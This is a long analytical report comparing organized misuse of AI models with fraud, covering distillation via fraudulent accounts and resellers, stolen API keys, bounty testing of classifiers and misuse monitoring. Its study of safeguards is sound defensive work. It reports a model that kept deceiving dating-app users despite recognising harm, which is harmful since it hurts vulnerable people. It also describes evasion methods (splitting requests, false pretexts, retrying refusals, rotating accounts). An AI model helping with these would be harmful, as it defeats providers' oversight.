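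A disguise that evades detection can still make the model less useful to the attacker. Under two of the disguises that attackers used against the oldest version, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32%. Dalvi and colleagues counted this kind of loss as a drawback of using a disguise. The large difference between the two scores suggests that an attacker who keeps searching might find a disguise that does less damage.

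Finding no successful attack in a bounty program doesn't prove that a system is secure. No participant found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer every question in the required detail, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic also found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifier itself was sound. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report those results separately, so the published figures come from Anthropic's own measurements.

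### What tests of single requests leave out

The bounty program made the classifier look weaker than it would be against organized misuse in some ways, because testers could make more than 100 attempts an hour without having to replace banned accounts and, in the later tests, received sample questions and the grading criteria. It also made the classifier look stronger, because testers had to report a success to collect the reward, which gave Anthropic a chance to fix the weakness, whereas a fraud group would keep it secret and use it from all its accounts.

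The price of accounts then matters as much as the strength of the classifier. Suppose it takes 200,000 attempts to find a weakness, and the provider bans an account after 100 blocked attempts. A group would use up 2,000 accounts, which would cost $500 at 25 cents each or $40,000 at $20 each. If the provider banned accounts after 10 blocked attempts, the group would need 20,000. A bounty test can help estimate the number of attempts, but not the price of accounts or how long each one would last.

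Some groups never need to find a weakness, because each of their requests looks harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that judge one request at a time can miss misuse spread over many requests, and that monitoring the whole series shows promise. But if a group divides the series among several accounts, the monitor also has to link those accounts. Relays make this harder. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often send many customers' requests through one shared credential, so the provider may see a fraud group and several honest businesses as a single customer.

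A test closer to organized misuse would adapt the Twitter experiment. With the provider's permission, testers would get a fixed budget, several months and no protection from ordinary bans. They would buy their own accounts and try to complete a harmless stand-in for a large fraud operation. The provider would then remove every account it could link to them, and the testers would start again with their remaining money. The test would mainly measure how much of the task they completed per dollar and how long they took to recover.

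## What AI providers report about organized misuse

Outside controlled tests, most public evidence on organized misuse of AI comes from providers' own reports on accounts they banned. Like court files, these reports describe how particular groups worked but not how common such groups are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the company's most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026 rather than typical ones.

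### Distillation through thousands of accounts

The largest reported cases, by number of user accounts, involve distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

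Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used reseller networks, which are unauthorized services that sell access to AI models through many accounts or keys they control. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Repetition across accounts exposed the campaigns. A single request for help with data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic received variations of the same request tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. These shortcuts saved effort but linked the accounts to one another, as Scattered Canary's variations of one email address did.

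Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. This shows how fast such a group can switch targets, but it isn't displacement, because MiniMax was moving to a better target and hadn't lost access to the old one.

Other US companies have made similar accusations. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has separately reported stopping attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

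By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and reporting much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
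| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |

Distillation may not have grown as fast as these figures suggest, because the periods differ and Anthropic strengthened its detection during the year. The count for Alibaba also rose sharply. In *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The later increase may include both new traffic and older traffic that Anthropic had not yet traced to Alibaba.

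Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how thinly each campaign spread its requests:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | At least 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

Accounts active for only part of a period would have had busier days than these averages suggest. Even so, a daily limit per account would have missed most of Moonshot's accounts unless it was low enough to affect ordinary customers too, though it might have caught some of Alibaba's.

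Moonshot's requests were also probably less repetitive than those in the February campaigns. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in those ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same. Customers had written these requests for their own purposes, so a detector that looks for repeated wording would have found little.

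### Why a stolen key hides its user

A group can also use someone else's access. Business customers' software usually connects to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that lets anyone who has it use the account at the customer's expense. Customers sometimes accidentally leave keys in published software, and thieves run automated searches for them. Anthropic says the keys in its cases came from customers' systems, not its own.

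A thief can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense. The key can also hide the thief from account-level monitoring, because it may belong to a real company with a payment history and months of ordinary work, and the thief's requests are mixed in with the company's own. The catheter group gained a similar advantage by buying suppliers that Medicare had already enrolled. If the provider blocks the key, it also interrupts an honest customer's work.

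In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. These cases don't show how long a stolen key usually lasts, because a theft is less likely to become a notable case if the owner notices unexpected charges and cancels the key within hours.

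Some thieves prepare for their stolen keys to be cancelled. They trick people into installing software that collects their login details and keeps sending the thieves new ones after the victim changes them.

Brokers sell much of this stolen access to reseller networks, which use each key until it stops working and then switch to another. Some resellers also defraud their customers. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

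Resellers can sell the conversations as well. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, distilled Claude partly from transcripts it bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with the provider, so banning accounts can stop it only by cutting off its suppliers.

Shared networks also make account linking less informative. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A link between two accounts may therefore show only that their users chose the same reseller.

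### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Groups with access to a model still have to get past its refusals, and some try to do so by asking for the work in pieces. An Iranian operator used Claude to develop software for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the work into small tasks that resembled ordinary web development. OpenAI reported similar behaviour in October 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, Russian-language operators asked for pieces of malicious software after OpenAI's models had blocked direct requests.

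A weapons group in northern Yemen combined this approach with false pretexts. It hid what its guidance software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

Operators also changed their wording when a model objected. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring.

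A false identity meant to deceive an operation's targets can also disguise its requests to an AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT draft emails to US officials and policy analysts from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. This identity made the users' requests look like requests for ordinary recruitment messages. OpenAI could not establish whether the users had sent the emails.

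A dating-app operation got past the safeguards without rewording anything. The operator, a China-based studio, built more than 20 apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, writing as more than 4,700 invented people. The studio also hired real people for video calls, with about one real profile for every three invented ones.

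The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude had identified the harm in its reasoning, including some where users described serious illness or distress. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, so general checks for fraudulent accounts may be more useful here than a misuse classifier that reads one exchange at a time.

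### Work divided among several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that banned groups increasingly appeared to use several AI models. Using several models isn't always evasion, since honest users also choose different tools for different jobs. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversations and others to suggest replies and make images. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI banned wrote text with ChatGPT and apparently made images with Google's Gemini. Each provider saw only part of the work in these cases, whatever the reason for dividing it.

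A refusal can also lead a group to use another model. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

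OpenAI searched public websites and found posts that matched the report. Most had almost no audience, and the videos had fewer than ten views each. The refusal did not stop the campaign, and the case can't show whether it made the campaign less effective. But when the user returned, OpenAI obtained a description of activity that had taken place elsewhere.

Biological research provides the clearest example of deliberate switching between models. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's misuse classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, although such work can also help scientists develop vaccines. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had designed it to use a competitor's model for requests that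 Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended any harm.

### Returns after bans

Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through other companies whose service did not retain the conversations, so investigators had less to examine.

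According to Anthropic, Alibaba had prepared for a ban. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. A ban like this costs a group the price of the accounts but may hardly interrupt its work. Similarly, sellers of fake Twitter accounts soon replaced the ones they had lost.

One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories supporting a political party.

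OpenAI reported in 2025 that a probable Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier ban. More recently, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that users OpenAI linked to a pro-Russian campaign had hidden their location to get around its restrictions.

A returning group may also try another provider. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspected repeat offenders on its platform, and this led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was using Claude to produce political posts.

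These cases don't show what share of banned groups return. A provider can count a return only if it recognizes the group, and a group that changes its identifying details and habits enough looks like a new customer.

### Evasion aimed at other companies' detectors

Much of the evasion in these reports is aimed at readers or other companies rather than the AI provider. OpenAI describes influence operations that removed long dashes from ChatGPT's text before publishing it, apparently because readers associate them with AI. Doing so garbled one article. The operators made these changes after ChatGPT had answered, so the changes could not have helped them get past OpenAI's checks. Likewise, the dating-app studio hid features from the companies that run app stores.

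In the most automated example, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malicious software. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use. The group attacked government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organizations. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that link the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

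The group was evading the security products protecting its victims' computers, not Anthropic's monitoring. An attacker can often get a copy of a security product and test against it in private, but can't do this with monitoring that runs on an AI provider's own systems. Because the group used Claude for this work, it also left a record that Anthropic's investigators could examine.

Anthropic argues that such automation shifts the burden back to defenders, because attackers may be able to change their software faster than security companies can update their products. This is plausible, but Anthropic presents it as a theoretical possibility and has not published how long each rebuild took or how often the new version worked against a real target.

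### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers looked for patterns by comparing each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

About 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malicious software. About 84% had used it for what the catalogue calls defense evasion, which means avoiding the victim's defences, not Anthropic's. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between computers inside a compromised network.

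Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. An account can therefore score well above zero without a known victim, so the score doesn't show whether an attack succeeded.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance alone could not plausibly explain a difference this large. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

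Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that the 832 accounts it studied were only some of those the company had banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them for a full assessment. Accounts that Anthropic stopped after one or two requests would rarely qualify. The study is therefore better evidence of what established attackers do with an AI model than of how many attackers there are.

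The highest-scoring case was a suspected state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It scored 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, so a monitor that counted suspicious techniques would not have ranked the group first. It stood out because its AI agents carried out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction.

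### How the cases compare with the six predictions

Organized actors tested before scaling up. One company that Anthropic accuses of distillation sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. This is stronger evidence of probing than card testing is, because each result showed whether the safeguards would block a technique. Thieves also tested stolen keys in bulk before using or selling them, which is much closer to card testing.

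The providers' reports contain no clear evidence of bunching. Detecting it would require counts of accounts just inside and just outside a known limit, which averages like those for Alibaba and Moonshot don't provide. The nearest equivalent is work that avoids the strictest classifiers. A researcher planning bird-flu experiments spent weeks using only Claude's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Two other researchers studied toxins that the classifiers weren't designed to cover, but they might have chosen the same subjects anyway.

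The evidence is strongest for spreading activity over many accounts, but this is partly because large networks leave more links to find. The models predict that groups will carefully maintain a few accounts when identities are expensive, and such a group would be less likely to appear in a provider's report.

The best evidence of displacement concerns Zhipu. It tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Fable, gave up when the safeguards interfered, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought their safeguards were weaker. Motives are rarely this clear in the fraud record, because card and loan data show only where fraud rose or fell.

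Sales of access to AI models are much better documented than sales of methods for misusing them. Reseller networks have many customers, and some thieves supply the networks with stolen keys. There are fewer signs of people passing on methods, though one influence operator was preparing a course and a Chinese state security office wrote a manual for its staff. Groups may also exchange methods in private, where an AI provider would not see them.

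The prediction that making evasion harder reduces total harm is largely untested. Anthropic estimates that the bird-flu researcher received mainly clerical help from the weaker models, which suggests that a safeguard can reduce the value of misuse without stopping it. Zhipu's switch is evidence against the prediction, because some of the activity that Fable's safeguards prevented moved to models with weaker safeguards. Measuring the net effect would require data from several providers on what groups spent and what they achieved.

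### Disputed accusations and interested parties

Providers' accounts of influence operations are easier to check than their accounts of distillation campaigns. Outsiders can look up an influence operation's posts, and in several cases journalists or other companies supplied the first lead. Attributing a distillation campaign depends mostly on private records of payments, network addresses and requests. Anthropic says that other companies confirmed some of its findings, but it has not published enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

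Providers often know little about the results of misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify them, and the scammers may have exaggerated to impress their managers.

Anthropic also has interests in the distillation dispute. The accused companies sell competing models, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. None of this shows the accusations are false, but it is a reason to want evidence that others can examine. Anthropic's admissions that its own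 safeguards failed, as in the dating-app case, are more credible because they don't serve its interests in the same way.

OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest when it reports on covert campaigns against data centers. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers covert operations that tried to influence American debates about AI. Its *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably based in China, that posed as Americans and criticized data centers. OpenAI needs new data centers, so it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with foreign influence. The operation may well have existed, but it is not evidence about the motives of real residents who object.

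In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's reports. The joint statement gives the accusations more weight, but it is only partly independent if the agencies relied on the AI companies' data, and the US government is competing with China over AI.

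DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about the February accusations, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu). Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, about the June accusation when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology.

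Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise describes distillation as widely accepted and treats the accusations as part of a political contest. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects that the companies used false identities, stolen keys and resellers to do it without permission. Pointing out that the technique is common does not address that objection.

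## Where AI misuse differs from fraud

Groups that misuse AI, much like fraud groups, test first, use many accounts and move on when a defence stops them. But AI providers work under different conditions from banks and benefit agencies, and most of the differences favour the adversary.

### Who reports the harm

Cardholders report many of the frauds their bank misses, so the bank can estimate what share it catches. If it blocks 800 frauds and cardholders report another 200, it caught about 80%. An AI provider that bans 800 malicious accounts has no similar count of the ones it missed. It may have missed 10 or 10,000, so its catch rate could be 99% or 7%.

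Victims rarely know that an AI model was involved, and LawAI, a research group on AI law, thinks the documented incidents are probably a small part of the total. Outsiders can't easily measure the rest. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that nobody had published a general evaluation of the main AI companies' in-house monitoring systems. Anthropic has since published its bounty tests, but those measure attacks by invited testers, not the misuse the company missed among real customers.

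Some frauds, such as those that use synthetic identities or willing patients, also produce few complaints. GAO could still estimate unemployment fraud from a sample of payments, but an AI provider would learn much less from a sample of accounts. At least 11% of unemployment benefits went to fraud, so even a modest sample would include many fraudulent payments. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 to find one.

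The missing complaints help the adversary because its accounts last longer and the provider trains its next classifier mainly on the kinds of misuse it already recognizes.

### How quickly each side finds out

An AI model's refusal reaches the user within seconds, while someone who files a false benefit claim may wait weeks for a decision. Card thieves also get quick answers, but they can lose a card with each blocked payment. Adversaries misusing AI lose almost nothing from a refused request until the provider bans the account, so they can make many more attempts.

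An attacker learns less from an answer than from a refusal, however. A thief whose payment goes through knows the fraud has worked, but someone who gets help with a weapon may be unable to judge it without building the weapon. The group in Yemen had to fire a rocket to find out that something was wrong. This delay helps the provider, but it is rare with software, which an attacker can usually test at once.

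The provider also has less time to correct a mistake. A bank can sometimes recover a transfer, and Medicare withheld most of the catheter suppliers' money after receiving their claims. Nobody can take back an answer that a model has already given, or data that an attacker has already copied.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors raise the alarm at the right time. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and marked a "harm window" in each harmful one, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. They gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm fell inside the window, because an earlier alarm would interrupt work that was still harmless.

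In some transcripts, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored these transcripts higher than harmless ones in about 95% of paired comparisons. But all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm within the window. Another AI model generated much of the material, so timing the alarm may be easier or harder in real attacks.

Anthropic describes a real attack in which hackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A monitor that reviewed accounts once a day would probably have flagged the attack only after it was over.

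### What happens after the answer

A fraudster whose payment is approved still has to get the money out, and investigators in the catheter case caught a banker and a courier at that step. Someone who gets a useful answer from an AI model needs no further step that the provider could block. A spy, for example, may want only the information. The Russian espionage group spent several days studying a stolen software kit for a drone's vision system and learned details of a product its maker had not announced.

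Criminals who misuse AI for profit still need to be paid. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. Another criminal ran an online shop for stolen card records. Banks might notice the payments but can't see what the criminals asked an AI model to do, while the AI provider can't see the payments. This helps the criminals, since neither has all the evidence. ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, argues that monitoring transactions is no longer enough, because the harm begins on technology platforms well before any money moves.

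Physical attacks also require more than a model's answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the remaining practical obstacles as part of the defence. It proposes using AI to strengthen society's protections, so that causing severe harm still takes considerable resources and skill even with a model's help. Those obstacles can stop an attacker the provider missed, but the provider doesn't control them.

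### What the provider can read

An AI provider can read the request itself, whereas a card issuer sees an amount, a merchant and the card's history. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists six kinds of information a monitor could use: the request, the model's initial answer, the earlier conversation, the user's past activity, other users' past activity and background information about the user. A card issuer has rough equivalents of only the last three.

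The text of a conversation can reveal both the purpose of the misuse and its victims. Anthropic could tell from one operator's activity that a breach of a software company had exposed the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Tax and colleagues report that e-commerce fraud investigators spend much of their time gathering evidence, whereas an AI provider already has much of the evidence it needs in the conversation.

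The same request to an AI model can be legitimate from one customer and criminal from another. To judge a disputed card payment, a bank needs to know whether the cardholder agreed to it, and the cardholder can usually tell the bank. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, gives the example of a request for help finding security flaws at a bank. A genuine security firm might want to fix the flaws, but an unknown organization in North Korea should not get the same help. To distinguish the two, the AI provider needs to know who is asking, and banks have much more practice at checking who their customers are.

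The adversary also writes the text and can leave out the incriminating part, whereas a card thief can't rewrite the cardholder's history. Seeing the content still gives the provider an advantage overall, because disguising a request takes effort and can make the answer less useful. The advantage shrinks when a group splits its work among several accounts or models.

### The same catch rate in two settings

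Fraud losses usually add up from many small cases, so a detector that misses a few of them can still do its job well. One biological or cyber attack could do more damage than thousands of frauds. In this invented example, a card issuer and an AI provider each have a detector that catches 95% of attempts:

| | Card fraud | Requests for help with a major attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100,000 | 20 |
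| Attempts that get through | 5,000 | 1 |
| Share of those that cause harm | 100% | 1% |
| Harm in each case | $500 | $10 billion |
| Average harm per year | $2.5 million | $100 million |

The card issuer has prevented $47.5 million in fraud. The remaining loss is predictable, since chance alone would rarely change it by more than about 3% from one year to the next, so the issuer can cover it from its fees. The AI provider's average annual harm is misleading, because in about 99 years out of 100 there would be no harm, and in the other year there would be $10 billion of it.

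To reduce its average to $2.5 million, the AI provider would have to catch 99.875% of attempts, or all but one in 800. At 20 attempts a year, it would take 40 years to see 800, so the provider could not confirm that rate from experience. It has to rely on artificial tests, which may not resemble what a determined group would try. The example also assumes a fixed 20 attempts a year, but a blocked group may be able to keep trying. If it can, and the detector's errors are independent, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of getting through a detector that catches 95% of attempts.

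In published tests, AI models vary widely in how often they refuse dangerous biology prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the least cautious model refused under 10% of them and the most cautious almost 100%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. These are shares of prompts, though, and most people who got an answer to one dangerous question would still be far from having a weapon.

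The severity of the harm therefore gives the adversary an advantage in a small class of cases, but much of the misuse that providers report is closer to ordinary fraud. The dating-app studio caused harm by sending millions of messages, and a provider that stopped 95% of them would have prevented most of that harm.

### Models that nobody monitors

A criminal who switches from copying cards to online payment fraud still has to get past a card network. A user whom an AI provider blocks can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and may then face no monitoring at all. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, once developers release such a model, they can never again control access to it or withdraw it. Users can also often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When the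 Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

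Later estimates are in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, puts the average lag across all kinds of ability at four months since January 2026. Estimates also vary with the test. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

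Cost is little obstacle to switching models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The open models can already do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

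According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and accuses it of distillation. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber attacks, and it points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

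A substitute limits what any safeguard can achieve. Suppose a group could make $10,000 from a task with the best closed model and $7,000 with an open one. It would spend at most $3,000 on getting past the closed model's safeguards, so it would give up sooner than if it had no alternative. But even a perfect safeguard would cost the group only $3,000, because it could still make $7,000 with the open model, which nobody monitors. Some criminals still use stolen keys to reach Claude, which suggests that they value it over open models, though the stolen keys may also just be cheap.

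A few months' delay helps more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to look for vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organizations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The delay recurs as long as the best closed models keep improving. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's July model was well below the newest closed models.

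In biology, the danger may depend on whether a model can help with a particular step at all. Once an open-weight model can, its lag behind closed models no longer offers any protection. SecureBio found that even the open-weight model that refused most often did so for less than half of the dangerous biology prompts, and it estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability.

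### Is fraud too different to be a guide?

The argument for setting the fraud record aside has a precedent in counterterrorism. After the September 11 attacks, some people in US national security hoped to find terrorists with the data mining methods that companies used against fraud. Jonas and Harper, in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, warned that this would waste money and misdirect investigators. Stanford CIS (2006) pointed out that card-fraud models learn from hundreds of thousands of known cases, while terrorist attacks are few and each one is different. Schneier, in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, agreed that data mining helps Visa keep fraud costs down but expected a search for something so rare to produce endless false alarms. A National Academies Press study expressed doubt that the methods would transfer easily or succeed at all.

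The most dangerous AI misuse has few confirmed examples, and there is little reason to expect the next case to resemble the last. The most encouraging finding from fraud is that a defence can work by making abuse unprofitable, even when some of it succeeds. This finding applies less well to AI misuse, because someone who wants to cause mass deaths is not seeking profit, and someone who wants money may be able to switch to an open-weight model. A provider that judged its safeguards by the standards of card fraud could therefore be satisfied with a catch rate that barely reduces the worst risk.

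One reason to use the fraud record is that there is little other evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes AI misuse monitoring as a nascent field and names fraud prevention among the more mature ones. AI providers have published only a few years of cases, which they selected themselves. They have published nothing similar to the fraud record, where auditors, courts and economists have independently examined the same programs and measured what some of the defences achieved.

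Fraud is also more varied than the usual comparison with card payments suggests. Some health-care fraud has no victim who complains, and the lenders in the pandemic loan program, like many AI providers, suffered little of the harm from the abuse they let through. Whether a group wants a payment or an answer from an AI model, its reasons for testing a detector or spreading its work over many accounts depend on what it would have to spend and what it would gain.

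Policy proposals for AI already borrow from finance. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that companies supplying computing power for AI identify their customers as banks do. Borrowing such ideas from fraud control is not evidence that they work for AI.

The critics of data mining objected mainly to searching a whole population for a pattern learned from very few examples. Jonas and Harper wanted agencies to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects, which is close to what fraud investigators and AI providers do when they start with one confirmed account and trace the accounts linked to it. An AI provider can also read a request for help with a weapon, which is much stronger evidence than an odd pattern in travel or telephone records. The objection therefore applies less to account linking and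 investigation than to scoring every user for signs of a rare plot.

The fraud record is a good guide to how adversaries behave and how much an imperfect defence helps when misuse does its damage through volume, as scams and resold access do. It is also useful evidence of how organized groups look for weaknesses when the threat is biological weapons or the most serious cyber attacks, but it can't be used to decide how many of those attempts monitoring can acceptably miss.

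## Countermeasures and what they cost legitimate users

Organized groups have mostly survived new defences by using something the defence did not cover, such as an older account, a new identity or another company's service. Defenders have six main ways to close these gaps, all of which also burden legitimate users. AI providers use some of them much more than others.

### Applying new checks to existing accounts

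If a provider checks only new customers, organized groups have a reason to keep their old accounts. Similarly, states kept paying false unemployment claims that they had approved before they began verifying identities. Suppose a group opens 1,000 accounts just before a new check begins, and the provider's other defences catch 2% of the remaining accounts each day. The group still has about 545 accounts after a month and about 160 after three months. If existing customers must also pass the check within a month, the group loses those 545 accounts at the deadline, except any that pass.

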